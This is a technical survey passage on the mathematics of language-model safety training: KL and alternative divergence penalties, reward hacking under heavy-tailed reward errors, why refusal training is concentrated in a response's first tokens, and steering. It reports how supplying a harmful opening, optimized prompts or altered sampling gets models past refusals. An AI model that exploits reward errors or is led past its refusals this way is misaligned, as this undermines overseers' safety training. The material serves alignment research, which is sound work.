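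They trace the problem to human raters. In their idealized analysis, which assumes unlimited comparison data and a correct model of how people choose, agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive. Their proposed fix subtracts β log(m_agree/m_correct) from the reward of every agreeing response when this quantity is positive. The resulting model has the smallest KL divergence from the original RLHF optimum of any model that agrees no more often than the base model. This is the same kind of projection that produced the minimal model earlier. They have not yet tested the fix in training.

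### Replacing the KL penalty

Since KL is essentially the only divergence that is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence, any replacement has to leave at least one of the two families. An f-divergence penalty has the form Σ base(y) f(π(y)/base(y)), where f is convex. Wang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to penalties of this kind. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the general optimum:

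π(y) = base(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

Here (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the slope of f, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For KL, f(x) = x log x has slope log x + 1, whose inverse is an exponential, so the formula gives the usual tilt. Wu and colleagues require f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero, which excludes the plain chi-squared penalty, f(x) = (x − 1)².

With a Bregman penalty built from a convex function F, the optimum instead satisfies:

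∇F(π) = ∇F(base) + (r − λ)/β

As β changes, the optimum moves along a straight line in the coordinates given by the gradient of F, up to the shift λ. These coordinates are log-probabilities for KL, and −1/π(y) for the log barrier F(π) = −Σ log π(y).

Under an f-divergence penalty, two responses with the same reward therefore gain or lose probability by the same factor, however rare each was before training, while under a Bregman penalty other than KL, the factor also depends on the starting probability. The table shows the optimal distribution for the example's rewards under four penalties, all with β = 1.

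| Penalty | Refuse | Deflect | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, for comparison | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| KL(new‖base) | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| KL(base‖new) | 0.711 | 0.128 | 0.161 |
| Chi-squared | 0.240 | 0.392 | 0.368 |
| Log barrier | 0.144 | 0.403 | 0.454 |

Each penalty has its own scale, so the same β does not mean the same strength, but the shapes of the resulting distributions can still be compared. Reversing the order of KL produces more refusal but also more compliance, because KL(base‖new) heavily penalizes suppressing what the base model did often. Under the chi-squared penalty, probabilities change linearly with reward and can reach zero, so the optimal model never complies when β is below about 0.39. The log barrier barely increases refusal, which was rare in the base model.

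Wu and colleagues also prove that, for every f-divergence they cover, a model can keep learning from new comparisons efficiently enough that its total shortfall from the optimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. That optimum differs for each penalty, so the theorem does not show which penalty would make a model safest.

*Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2026) uses a family of Bregman penalties set by a parameter α, from the log barrier at α = 0 to KL at α = 1. The method leaves the weights alone and changes the next-token probabilities while a model revises an earlier attempt at a problem. It scores each token by its log-probability with feedback on the attempt in the prompt, minus its log-probability without the feedback. It then maximizes the average score minus the penalty, with a step size in place of 1/β.

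For a rare token with probability p, the change in log-probability is roughly p^(1−α) times the change that the exponential formula would give. If a token has a probability of one in a million and a score 10 above average, the exponential tilt with a step size of 1 can multiply its probability by up to about 22,000. The log barrier raises it by at most 0.05%, even with the step size of 48 that Block and colleagues used. This smaller change helps when scores for unlikely tokens are unreliable. Small steps provably improve correctness if the score and the chance of a correct answer have a positive covariance, which is weighted toward likely tokens when α is below 1.

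The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, on two coding and two math benchmarks, with two ways of showing the model its earlier attempts. The log barrier had the highest average accuracy in all eight settings, although some of its leads over the KL penalty were very small. When the model combined several earlier attempts at the AIME 2025 math problems, accuracy was 80.7% with prompting alone, 84.5% with the KL penalty's exponential tilt and 85.9% with the log barrier. When the model revised only its last attempt at these problems, the log barrier reduced how often it repeated a wrong answer that a reviewer had flagged, from 44.3% to 21.7%.

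None of these tasks involved safety, where protecting unlikely tokens could be a drawback. A base model that usually complies gives refusals a low probability, which safety training needs to raise. In the three-response example, a larger step can compensate. With a step 4.4 times as large, the log barrier brings refusal to two-thirds and gives deflection and compliance almost the same probabilities as KL does. The choice of penalty should matter more over a whole vocabulary, where most tokens are extremely unlikely.

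### Matching ratios instead of distributions

Bregman divergences can also serve as training losses, without changing which model is optimal. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, start from a reward for helpfulness and subtract a constant C from it for every unsafe response. The optimum is again a tilt, and it fixes the odds between any two responses as a product of three factors:

- the base model's odds
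- the odds that people find the first response more helpful, raised to the power 1/β
- exp(−C/β) if only the first response is unsafe, exp(C/β) if only the second is, and 1 otherwise

Suppose people judge compliance more helpful than refusal by 9 to 1, and β = 1. The base model favors compliance by 6 to 1, so training for helpfulness alone would raise the odds to 54 to 1. A safety penalty of C = 5.78 divides them by 324, which gives the aligned model's odds of 1 to 6.

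Training then fits the model's ratios to the ratios in the preference data by minimizing a Bregman divergence, which is defined by a strictly convex function. With enough model capacity, every such function gives the same optimum, but the choice of function changes how much weight each pair gets during training. The logistic function gives SafeDPO, an existing method that adds a safety margin to DPO. Others give more weight to pairs in which the safe response was preferred but the model still favors the unsafe one.

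A very large C makes training unstable, so in practice the method uses a moderate C, swaps the labels when people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. The proof of a common optimum applies to the original loss, for which this version is only a surrogate. In experiments with models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, the method improved the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

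### Alignment losses as divergence estimators

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, connect training losses to divergences in another way. They show that several common losses estimate the divergence between two sets of training responses, the preferred ones and the rejected ones. Their argument uses the fact that many divergences equal the maximum of some average over all possible scoring functions T. For KL, one such formula is:

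KL(preferred‖rejected) = max over T of [average of T over preferred − log of the average of exp(T) over rejected]

The best T is the log of the preferred probability minus the log of the rejected probability, plus any constant. If T is β times the model's log-ratio, maximizing this expression trains the model and estimates the divergence at the same time. The result is again a tilt of the base model, and the reward depends on how much more common a response is among the preferred examples than among the rejected ones. Haldar and colleagues match other losses to other divergences. For example, KTO, which learns from responses labeled good or bad, corresponds to total variation distance. They also propose a new loss, KLDO, based on KL.

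The estimated divergence compares the preferred and rejected responses in the data, so it doesn't measure how far the model has moved. Suppose 80% of preferred responses to a harmful prompt are refusals, compared with 20% of rejected ones. The divergence between the two sets is 0.83 nats for any β. If the base model refuses 10% of the time, the optimal model refuses 64% of the time at β = 1 and 97% at β = ½, and its divergence from the base model rises from 0.86 to 2.08 nats.

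The framework also offers an explanation for why safety training separates harmful and harmless prompts in a model's activations. If the preferred response is a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful answer for harmless ones, the model must treat the two kinds of prompt differently to reduce the loss, so it implicitly learns to classify prompts by safety. Haldar and colleagues found that this kind of data produced a wider separation than ordinary preference data. Their distance measure was also a statistically significant indicator of safety, and attacks succeeded less often on models with more separation.

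That correlation does not establish that separation makes a model refuse. Messenger's Llama model is a counterexample because it kept a clear separation after fine-tuning had removed its refusals. Separation may indicate only that a model distinguishes harmful prompts, not how it responds to them.

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, extend the framework to numerical rewards by treating responses with above-average reward as preferred and the rest as rejected. They prove that, for suitable losses and unlimited samples, repeating this comparison after every update makes the model converge on the responses with the highest reward, instead of stopping at a tilt that keeps some probability on everything else. Because this is risky if the reward is wrong, they also propose a version that mixes in human preference data, which reduced the exploitation of reward errors in safety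 training.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty alone may not prevent this kind of exploitation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a learned reward as the true quality of a response plus an error. The rewards of the base model's responses are heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. In that case, they prove that some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If the error makes the tail heavy, such a model may have no higher true quality than the base model.

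When rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by giving extreme responses slightly more probability. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, so one response in 10¹⁸ has a reward above a million. Raising the total probability of these responses to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward but only about 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of exp(−x), the same change would add about 10 nats. A heavy tail also makes the tilted distribution's normalizing constant, Z, infinite, so there is no optimum. A real model with a limited response length has finitely many responses and a finite Z, but a few extreme rewards can dominate it.

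The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true quality without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

They also examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. On text generated by a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails, although the results for random tokens were less clear. A search for inputs with extreme rewards found none worth exploiting. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence for a reward gain of less than 0.03. These tests did not find heavy-tailed errors in practice, but other reward models could still have them.

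Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if the reward's tails are about as light as a normal distribution's, the gain in reward grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence. In that case, a penalty that keeps the divergence small also keeps the gain small.

Researchers have also tried changing the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, by Huang, Zhan and colleagues, proposes a chi-squared approach to DPO-style training. Wu and colleagues describe its penalty as a mixture of chi-squared and KL that makes training more robust to reward errors. In the heavy-tailed example above, the change with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. The increase in average error is at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the error's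 variance under the base model, so chi-squared limits the increase only if that variance is finite. Mixing in KL keeps every response possible. If one response's probability stays the same, a response with a reward 10β higher becomes about 22,000 times as likely as before under KL, but only about 5 times as likely under the mixture.

Another approach is to bound the reward. Balashankar and colleagues replace each response's raw reward with the fraction of the base model's responses that score lower. This fraction lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail, and they found that using it reduced reward hacking. But a bounded reward can still rank responses wrongly, and a small enough β would concentrate the model on whichever response it ranks highest.

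### When training does not reach the tilt

Supervised refusal training has no explicit reward and usually no KL penalty. Its loss is KL(data‖model) plus a constant, so if every example for a prompt is a refusal, the loss is lowest when the model always refuses that prompt. In the example, such a model would be 2.30 nats from the base model. How close training gets to this depends on the learning rate, when training stops, and the other examples in the mix. A researcher can calculate an implicit reward afterwards, but it only restates the outcome.

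Even with an explicit reward, training only approximates the tilt, because developers estimate the reward from a limited number of comparisons and the optimizer can only adjust the weights of a particular network. Kang shows that some parts of the optimum are easier to learn than others. Earlier guarantees for matching the whole distribution to within an error ε require a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, while learning which response has the highest reward requires only about log(1/ε) if the best response leads by a fixed margin. Training can therefore identify refusal as the best response well before it learns the correct probability of compliance, which affects whether an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

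The formula for the tilt also describes only whole responses, while a network produces them one token at a time. A change in the odds of refusing could come mostly from the first few tokens or build up over the whole response.

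## At which tokens does the distribution change?

Because the probabilities of its tokens multiply, a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Averaging this sum over the aligned model's responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(aligned‖base) = Σₜ E[KL(aligned(·|cₜ)‖base(·|cₜ))]

Here cₜ is the context at position t (the prompt and the tokens written so far), and E is an average over the contexts that the aligned model reaches. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) points out that the terms add up to the divergence of whole responses only if the contexts come from those same responses. A position can therefore contribute little either because the models agree there or because the aligned model rarely reaches the contexts where they disagree.

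### Measurements on harmful answers

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the pre-trained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They paired each of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI safety benchmark with a harmful answer written by another model, then computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token distributions at each position in the answer. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the first 20 tokens.

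Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that the aligned models almost never write, so their measurements cannot be added up with the chain rule. The measurements show how differently the two models would continue a harmful answer that has already begun, and the difference is small after a few tokens.

The openings of refusals are also very uniform. The chat version of Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues supplied such an opening to the pre-trained models, the rate of harmful responses fell sharply:

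| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, pre-trained | Gemma-7B, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These models had already learned in pre-training how a refusal continues, so safety training could prevent most harmful responses just by making the opening of a refusal likely. The weakness is that the models continue a harmful opening just as readily. When a response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with the first 40 tokens.

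### Why the training signal fades

In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) argues that this pattern follows from the training objective. He considers training that minimizes the KL divergence from the base model plus λ times the expected harm, where harm is a score between 0 and 1 for the complete response.

The proof starts by splitting harm into contributions from each token. Let hₜ be the expected harm given the first t tokens, and let Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ be the change when token t appears. The changes add up to the final score:

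harm = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

Each response in the three-response example can be written as two tokens, the first being "No" or "Well". "No" always leads to refusal, while "Well" leads to deflection or compliance, depending on the second token. The base model starts with "No" 10% of the time, and after "Well" it complies two-thirds of the time. If only compliance is harmful, expected harm starts at 0.6. It falls to 0 after "No"; after "Well" it rises to 0.67, and the second token then moves it to 0 or 1. Given the text so far, each change averages zero because hₜ₋₁ is the expected value of hₜ.

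The next step uses the score function, the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. The gradient of expected harm is the average of harm times the score function of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. Multiplying out the two sums pairs every change in harm with the score at every position. Most of the products average to zero:

- If the change came earlier than the token, it is already fixed when the model picks the token, and the score averages to zero.
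- If the change comes later, it averages to zero whatever the token was.

Only the pairs at the same position remain:

∇E[harm] = Σₜ E[Cov(hₜ, ∇log p(yₜ|cₜ))]

The gradient at a position is therefore the covariance between the expected harm after the token, hₜ, and the token's score function. If the response's harmfulness is already certain, hₜ is the same for every possible next token, so the covariance is zero and harm contributes no gradient there. The KL penalty then favors leaving the distribution as it was. In the example, this applies to the wording of a refusal after "No".

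Real responses are rarely this clear-cut. The pre-trained Llama model still gave harmful answers 16.4% of the time after "I cannot", so those two words don't determine whether a response is harmful. Young also proves a version of the result for such cases. He calls the average of Δₜ² the harm information at position t, written Iₜ. The squared length of the gradient there is at most Iₜ times a bound on the Fisher information, and the Iₜ add up to the total variance of harm. If safety training is weak and each position has its own parameters, the KL divergence at a position is at most proportional to Iₜ.

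Transformers use the same weights at every position, so a change that makes refusals more likely at the start of a response also shifts the distribution over later tokens. Young shows that these shifts don't correlate with expected harm beyond the point where harm is certain. A nonzero divergence late in a response is therefore not evidence that safety training targeted those tokens.

### The tilt at each token

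The exact solution of the KL-penalized problem has the same property, whatever algorithm finds it. To get the tilt's probability for a first token, add up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with it. The same sum works from any context c and gives, for each next token a:

π*(a|c) = base(a|c) · M(c, a) / M(c), where M(c) = E_base[exp(r/β) | c]

M(c) is the average exponentiated reward over everything the base model might write after c, and M(c, a) is the same average after adding token a. The token's log-ratio is log M(c, a) − log M(c). Zhang (2026) proves this form for text generation in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. An earlier version appears in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), where the best weight for a partial text is an expectation over what could follow. When the log-ratios are summed over a response,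 the terms cancel except at the two ends, leaving r/β − log Z, the log-ratio of the whole response. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) describes this as a standard identity.

If every continuation of c has the same reward, M(c, a) equals M(c) for every token, and the tilt keeps the base model's distribution. In the two-token example with β = 1, the exponentiated rewards are 36 for refusing, 4 for deflecting and 1 for complying:

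| Token choice | Base model | Average exp(reward) afterwards | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.1 | 36 | 2/3 |
| "Well" | 0.9 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Deflect, after "Well" | 1/3 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Comply, after "Well" | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Multiplying the probabilities along each path recovers the aligned model's probabilities of 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9. If the base model had several ways to finish a refusal after "No", the tilt would not change their relative frequencies.

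The first token contributes 0.93 nats. The second contributes nothing after "No" and 0.23 nats after "Well". The aligned model starts with "Well" a third of the time, so the second token contributes 0.08 nats on average. The total is 1.01 nats, as before, and 92% of it comes from the first token. With very weak training on the same rewards, the first token's share would be only about 70%, which is the share of the reward's variance it determines. Stronger training raises the first token's share because fewer responses reach the second choice.

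Some token-level methods average the reward over the base model's continuations before exponentiating, rather than after, and use the result to tilt each token. Zhang shows that this generally leads to a different model. In the example, the probability of "No" would be 72% instead of 67%. Both methods leave the distribution unchanged once the tokens so far determine the reward.

However, the tilt does change some late tokens. Halving β lowers the aligned model's probability of starting with "Well" to 4%, but raises its probability of deflecting after "Well" to 8/9. The change after "Well" grows from 0.23 to 0.67 nats, while its contribution to the total falls to 0.03. A model with the optimal first token and the base model's second token would score only 0.08 below the best possible 1.69 at β = 1, and 0.02 below the best possible 2.45 at β = ½. As training gets stronger, the exact optimum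 would recover from a bad start more often, but the objective rewards this less.

Qi and colleagues give a similar explanation for RLHF. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely generates the harmful openings for which it could be penalized. This explains their measurements better than an account based only on early tokens settling the reward. A model can usually still refuse five tokens into a harmful answer, so if the reward gives credit for stopping, the tilted distribution should differ from the base model's at that point. The change is concentrated on early tokens partly because the optimum is, and partly because missing the optimum in rare contexts barely lowers the objective.

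To test how early in a response the reward is settled, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on truncated responses. With one dataset, accuracy on a standard benchmark was 75.85% after training on full responses and 76.35% after training on only the first 40% of each response. The early part was enough to rank most pairs, although 40% of a response is far more than a few tokens. The effect extends beyond safety, since these were general preference datasets.

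A better test moves the decision to a later token. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write an assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision, and then a reply. The divergence from the same model before this training spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. The change moved with the decision instead of staying at the first token, as both Young's theorem and the tilt predict. In one version, the reward checked only that the decision was right and that some reply followed, so the tilt predicts almost no change in the reply once the decision is fixed. Training nevertheless made the reply after a given decision safer, possibly because the same weights produce both the decision and the reply.

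### When the next token is already predictable

Young's theorem covers training that scores responses the model generates. In supervised refusal training, the loss is instead computed on every token of a written refusal, including tokens that don't affect safety. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation that also applies to supervised refusal training. They define autoregressive consistency as a base model's tendency to continue a response as it began, so that after some position the next token has probability above 1 − ε.

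Supervised training raises the logit of the correct token at a rate of one minus its current probability. If the base model already gives the token a probability of 0.98, the rate is only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove that late tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient in both supervised training and DPO, and that this holds over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps. Most of the gradient comes from the early tokens, to which the base model gives low probability.

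They tested the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off at only around 0.5, since there are many ways to phrase the same thing. These measurements support the general tendency, but with ε = 0.5, their bound on the softmax's sensitivity is 1, which every distribution satisfies, so we learn little from the theorem about models this uncertain.

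The two explanations differ in when the gradient vanishes. In Young's account, this happens when the remaining tokens cannot affect harm, even if the model is very unsure of its wording. Lyu and colleagues describe a gradient that vanishes when the model is sure of the next token, even if that token matters for safety. Both conditions tend to hold after the opening of an ordinary refusal, so measuring the divergence on refusals cannot distinguish the two explanations. Both could be right, and how much each contributes may depend on the training method.

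Bach and colleagues focus more on how gradients travel through the network. They argue that early tokens receive stronger signals because they influence every later prediction, while signals for later tokens weaken along longer chains of computation. To find where learning was incomplete, they count base-favored tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives more probability than the aligned model does. These are mostly punctuation and formatting.

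This count is hard to interpret. Probabilities sum to one, so any two different distributions have some base-favored tokens. For harmful prompts, the count was also higher at early positions (about 45) than at later ones (about 35), although the early positions had changed most. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 instruction-tuned model, so some differences may come from the change of version.

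Their intervention is more informative because it shows that the small differences after the opening do carry information about safety. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, they lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favored more than the Instruct model did, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This moves the output distribution past the aligned model's, roughly along the line in log-probability space that runs from the base model through the aligned model. With a harmful opening of four tokens, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most benchmark scores changed by less than two points. This does not contradict Young, whose result applies only once harm is certain, because four tokens may be too few to make it certain.

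### What deeper refusals require

If both the objective and the data favor early tokens, more of the same training should not make refusals much deeper. Qi and colleagues changed the data instead. They continued training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions paired with refusals. Half of the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model had to learn to stop partway. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original responses to preserve its other behavior.

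The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, and the model became much safer there:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful continuation after 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful continuation after 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Attacks with optimized prompts, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Attacks with altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark | 46.3% | 46.6% |

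The gains were largest for the kind of failure the training examples covered. The model also remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful data.

Young provides a theoretical version of this approach. His modified objective adds a penalty when the model fails to start a refusal after a harmful partial answer. At positions where harm is already certain, the optimum is another exponential tilt, which adds the penalty's weight to the log-odds of starting a refusal. If the base model starts a refusal 1% of the time, a weight of 5 raises this to 60%, with a KL divergence from the base model of 2.1 nats in that context. The rarer refusals are in the base model, the larger the weight needed to reach a given refusal probability. Young has not tested the objective in training.

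He concludes that deeper safety needs a larger total divergence from the base model and may therefore reduce some capability. This conclusion depends on how the divergence is averaged over contexts. His formula weights the recovery penalty and the KL penalty equally in each context, but the usual KL penalty covers only responses the model itself writes. Harmful partial answers are rare among these responses, so a large change in how the model continues them adds little to the total. The nearly unchanged MMLU score fits this view.

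Lyu and colleagues argue that a response can turn harmful at any point, even after a long and proper refusal, and that the same tendency to continue what has begun will then keep it harmful. On this view, a model should learn to return to a refusal from anywhere in a response, so depth may be the wrong target. Safety tests that check only how responses begin would miss this failure. Evaluators therefore need to measure recovery at several positions.

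### How much is restyling?

Changing a few opening words might require very little change inside the model. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They trained only a pre-trained model's final linear layer, which turns the last hidden state into logits, to reproduce the aligned model's next-token distributions. They call what this layer can learn superficial knowledge, because it can change which tokens the model chooses but not how the model processes the text.

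In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, the new layer recovered all of the measured improvement in safety and toxicity. Across the two sizes, it recovered 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% in math. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the new layer reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful responses from 66% to 0%, the same rate as the chat version. Showing the pre-trained model a few example conversations in its prompt, without any training, reduced the rate to 7%.

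The new layer also brought the divergence from the aligned model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, but a gap remained at later positions. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to reasoning and the use of context. In one problem about the cost of pastries, the modified model copied the chat version's step-by-step layout and got the three subtotals right ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

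Safety scores of zero on direct requests do not show whether the modified model would refuse disguised requests, or recover from a harmful opening, as often as the chat version. The result also does not mean that recognizing harm is superficial, because a linear layer can make a model refuse harmful requests only if the hidden states it receives already differ between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. In these models, pre-training had produced that difference, and the new layer only had to connect it to the right opening words.

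## How does a change in weights or activations become a change in outputs?

Chen and colleagues retrained only the final layer, where weights and logits have a simple relationship because each logit is a weighted sum of the entries in the last hidden state. Ordinary safety training changes weights throughout the network, and the effects of those changes pass through many nonlinear layers before reaching the logits. If the weight changes are small, though, the resulting change in the logits is still approximately linear in them.

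### A small weight delta is a tilt

Let θ be the base model's weights, δ the weight delta, and s(y) the gradient of the base model's log-probability of response y with respect to the weights. To first order:

log-ratio(y) ≈ δ·s(y)

Each response y has its own gradient, s(y), which points in the direction that would raise its log-probability fastest. A small weight delta δ changes that log-probability by approximately δ·s(y), so the response becomes more likely if δ points partly along its gradient and less likely if δ points against it. Exponentiating gives aligned(y) ≈ base(y) · exp(δ·s(y)), which is an exponential tilt with δ·s(y) in place of reward/β.

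The ideal tilt can use any reward, but a small weight change δ can only produce scores of the form δ·s(y), where s(y) is the gradient of the log-probability of response y with respect to the weights. A training step of size η along one response's gradient changes the log-probability of another response by about η times the dot product of their gradients. If refusing a dangerous question and refusing a harmless one with similar wording have nearly the same gradient, a small step that makes the first refusal more likely also makes the second more likely.

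Because the first-order formula is linear in δ, adding two weight deltas multiplies their tilts. If one delta doubles the odds of refusal against compliance and another triples them, their sum multiplies the odds by six. Subtracting a delta inverts its tilt, and halving it takes the square root of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Near the base model, scaling a weight delta therefore moves the outputs along the log-probability line.

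The effects of small weight changes on a logit approximately add, but those of larger changes may not, because the weights interact. Suppose the refusal logit is the product of two weights in successive layers, both equal to 1. Adding 0.1 to either weight raises the logit by 0.1, and adding 0.1 to both raises it by 0.21, close to the sum. Adding 1 to either weight raises the logit by 1, but adding 1 to both raises it by 3. This multiplies the odds of refusal by about 20, whereas multiplying the factors from the two separate changes would give only about 7.4.

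### Fisher information in weight space

With F as the Fisher information at the base model's weights, the local formula for KL divergence derived earlier becomes:

KL(base‖new) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The quantity δᵀFδ is the variance of δ·s(y) under the base model, so the divergence is about half the variance of the log-ratio. In the three-response example, the rewards have a variance of 1.26 under the base model, and half of that is the 0.63 nats that the local formula gave for the whole change.

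F can have very different curvatures in different directions. If two perpendicular directions have curvatures of 100 and 0.01, an update of length 0.1 produces a KL divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5 nats, in the first direction and 0.00005 nats in the second. An update in the second direction would have to be 100 times as long to produce the same divergence as one in the first.

F also depends on the prompts. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 on harmful prompts and 0.01 on all others, and one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. An update of length 0.1 along it then gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats on harmful prompts, but only about 0.00055 nats on average across all prompts. A Fisher matrix estimated from ordinary text could therefore make a large change in safety behavior look negligible.

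### Carrying the Fisher matrix back to a hidden layer

The same reasoning applies to activations. Let h be a hidden state at some layer and J the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in h into the resulting change in the final hidden state. Let H be the Fisher information at the final hidden state. Each token has a vector that the model multiplies by the final hidden state to get the token's logit, and H is the covariance of these vectors under the model's current next-token probabilities. Substituting Jδh for the change in the final hidden state gives:

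KL(before‖after) ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, where G = JᵀHJ

For example, suppose two directions in the final hidden state both have a curvature of 1. If the later layers stretch one direction tenfold and shrink the other tenfold, the curvatures at the earlier layer are 100 and 0.01.

This also connects weights to activations. If a layer's weight matrix changes by ΔW and its incoming activation is x, its output changes by ΔW·x. For one rank-one piece of the delta, σuvᵀ, the cost at a single position in the text is:

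½ σ² (v·x)² (uᵀGu)

The effect therefore depends on the piece's strength, how strongly the prompt activates its input direction, and how sensitive the later layers are to its output direction. In a full model, the weight change also acts at every earlier position, so some of the effect reaches the current token through attention.

Picozzi tested the hidden-layer version of the local formula by perturbing activations a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through models from six families, the smallest with 125 million parameters. He computed each prediction before the perturbation and fitted no constants. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000. Because the steps were deliberately small, this result mainly confirms that these networks are smooth enough for the formula to work over measurable distances. The experiment did not test changes to weights.

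A second experiment tested changes that researchers make in practice. Picozzi used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features, to remove one active feature at a time from a model with 410 million parameters. Across 303 removals, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength.

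### Steering without disturbing other outputs

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector, as in the experiments that added a refusal direction to make a chat model refuse harmless requests. Park and colleagues study how to choose the vector at the final hidden state, given a linear probe, a vector β whose dot product with the hidden state measures a concept.

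The usual method adds the probe's weight vector β to the hidden state. This is the shortest change, in ordinary distance, that reaches a given probe score. Park and colleagues call it a type mismatch, because a probe is a rule for scoring hidden states and adding β treats it as a displacement between them. Rules and displacements scale differently. If we multiply one coordinate of the hidden state by ten, displacements along it grow tenfold, but the probe's weight on it has to shrink to a tenth to give the same score.

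Dual steering instead chooses, among the hidden states that reach the target score, the one with the smallest KL(before‖after). When this state exists, its mean coordinates provably equal the original ones plus a multiple of β. The mean coordinates here are the average of the token vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the next token is "father", "mother" or "friend", with token vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The probe (1, 0) measures the log-odds of "mother" against "father". Adding it to the hidden state raises the logits of "mother" and "friend", because both have a 1 in the first position. The mean coordinates are the combined probability of "mother" and "friend", followed by the probability of "friend". Adding a positive multiple of (1, 0) to the mean coordinates instead raises the probability of "mother" and leaves that of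 "friend" unchanged.

| Next token | Before | Euclidean steering | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| mother | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| friend | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Both methods change the odds of "mother" against "father" from 1:6 to 6:1. Euclidean steering shifts the output distribution by 1.27 nats and dual steering by 0.90. The difference (0.38 nats before rounding) comes entirely from the unwanted change in the probability of "friend".

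The theorem covers more general cases if the output distribution factorizes, meaning that the concept affects only how probability is divided within matched pairs such as "father" and "mother". The KL divergence is then the sum of a fixed term for changing the concept and a term for changes to everything else, so minimizing the sum also minimizes the second term. This argument works only if the original distribution comes first in the KL divergence. In the other order, the term for changing the concept depends on how much probability the pairs have after steering, and a method can reduce that term by moving probability to unrelated tokens.

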